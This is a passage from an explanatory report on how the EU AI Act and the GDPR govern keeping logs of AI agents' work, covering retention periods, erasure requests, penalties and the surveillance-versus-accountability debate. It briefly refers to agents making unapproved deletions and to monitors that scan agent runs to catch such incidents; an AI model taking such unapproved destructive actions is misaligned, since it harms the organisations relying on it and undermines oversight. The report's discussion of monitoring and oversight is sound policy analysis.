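- Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. In the Act, a deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as the company that buys a hiring agent.

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other European or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

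High-risk systems include those that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, so the hiring agent would normally count as one. An agent that writes software or cleans up a server is usually not high-risk, in which case these articles do not require anyone to log its work.

The duties for AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the start of the duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

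Article 12 does not specify how detailed the log must be. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the time of each use and the input data that led to a match. A company could argue that a list of applications, scores and decisions is enough for the hiring agent. An investigator could use such a log to compare rejection rates between groups of applicants, but not to see what the agent had written about any of them.

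The words "under its control" matter for zero retention. If a software firm sells a hiring agent and the logs exist only on its customers' servers, the duty to keep them falls mainly on those customers. They can't rely on the 30-day retention that a model company requires for its own monitoring, because the Act's minimum is six times as long.

### The GDPR's limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any log with information about identifiable people. Two of its principles restrict logging directly. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), lets an organisation keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires.

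Data protection law covers a log with aliases if someone could use additional information to connect the aliases to people, but it does not cover truly anonymous statistics.

The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping personal data. A company can keep it for 30 days if it has a lawful basis and a real need. The GDPR also protects personal data, not trade secrets, so Willing is too broad in writing that regulated firms could not adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data breached privacy frameworks and the GDPR. Whether a provider needs to hold the data itself is a harder question. Anthropic now offers a system that scans data in the customer's own account, so a customer's lawyers can argue that a less intrusive method exists.

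When harm is rare, it is difficult to judge which data is necessary. A monitor that looks for unapproved deletions clearly needs the commands and the approvals, and it rarely needs the text of an employee's email. But nobody knows in advance which detail will explain an unforeseen incident. Investigators have a sound reason to keep records that might be useful one day, but that possibility is a poor justification under the GDPR, which requires a specified purpose.

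### When one law requires keeping and another deleting

Suppose the hiring agent rejects an applicant, who asks the company three months later to erase her data. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the company must keep the required logs for at least three more months. The GDPR allows this because the right to erasure in Article 17 does not cover data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

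The exception covers only what the obligation requires. The company could keep the application number, the score, the decision and the time. It would need a separate justification to keep a full transcript of the applicant's interview or the agent's reasoning about her. It might have one, since Article 17 also exempts data needed for legal claims. The applicant could sue for discrimination, and the transcript might be her best evidence.

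A practical way to satisfy both laws is to store content separately from events, as the OpenTelemetry conventions allow. The company keeps a short entry on each event for the full period and deletes the messages and documents earlier. However, an investigator starting in the fifth month will find out what the agent did but often not why.

Regulators have dealt with similar conflicts over ordinary security logs. In 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended that organisations usually keep these logs for six months to a year, or longer where a particular risk or legal duty justifies it. That range meets the AI Act's minimum and would have preserved most of the records behind the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Under a six-month limit, however, the records of a January incident might have been deleted before Anthropic searched for it in August.

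The difference in penalties gives companies a reason to favour deleting logs. The maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's basic principles is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a large company that breaches the AI Act's logging duties is €15 million or 3 percent.

### Surveillance and accountability

The surveillance objection is that a monitor has to search everyone's activity to find the few who do harm. In the earlier example of 10 million runs, reviewers who checked every flag from an excellent monitor would read the records of about a hundred harmless runs for each harmful one they found. Those records also include messages from people like the employee with cancer, who had no chance to refuse.

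Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers. A government that wanted to track thousands of people's dealings with their banks, employers and doctors would once have had to approach each of these separately. It could instead approach one company whose agents handle those dealings.

Promises about access may not last. In May 2025 an American court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero retention because there was nothing to preserve, which suggests that not creating a record is the only reliable protection.

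Keeping logs for accountability also serves people who never used the agent. A rejected applicant can't prove discrimination without records of how the agent treated other applicants. OpenAI was able to notify the organisations its agents had affected because it still had logs to search. If it had deleted them to protect privacy, people whose data an agent had accessed might never have found out.

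Deleting logs can also protect powerful companies. A company that uses agents to set prices or reject claims knows what it instructed them to do, but without logs a regulator has only the company's account. Society already accepts detailed records where one person's actions can harm many others. Chan and colleagues mention the US futures regulator, which collects identifiable information about traders whose positions exceed a certain size so that it can combine their activity across brokers.

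Much of the conflict is about who may read the records and for what purpose. Requiring an outside adjudicator's approval to open a log preserves evidence for the applicant and prevents a curious manager from reading it. A later law or court order could still change the conditions of access while the log exists, so this only partly answers the objection. The answer is most convincing for high-risk uses, where the possible harm to others is large, and least convincing for a personal agent that reads its owner's mail.

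The new customer-held systems don't provide this kind of independent control. They protect a company's data from its AI provider, but they may let the company learn more about its staff, because their agents' conversations are now stored in its cloud account. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records. An employee could then have a say in whether a manager reads his agent's log. The designs OpenAI and Anthropic have published give no such say to employees, or to people who appear in a log without having used the agent.
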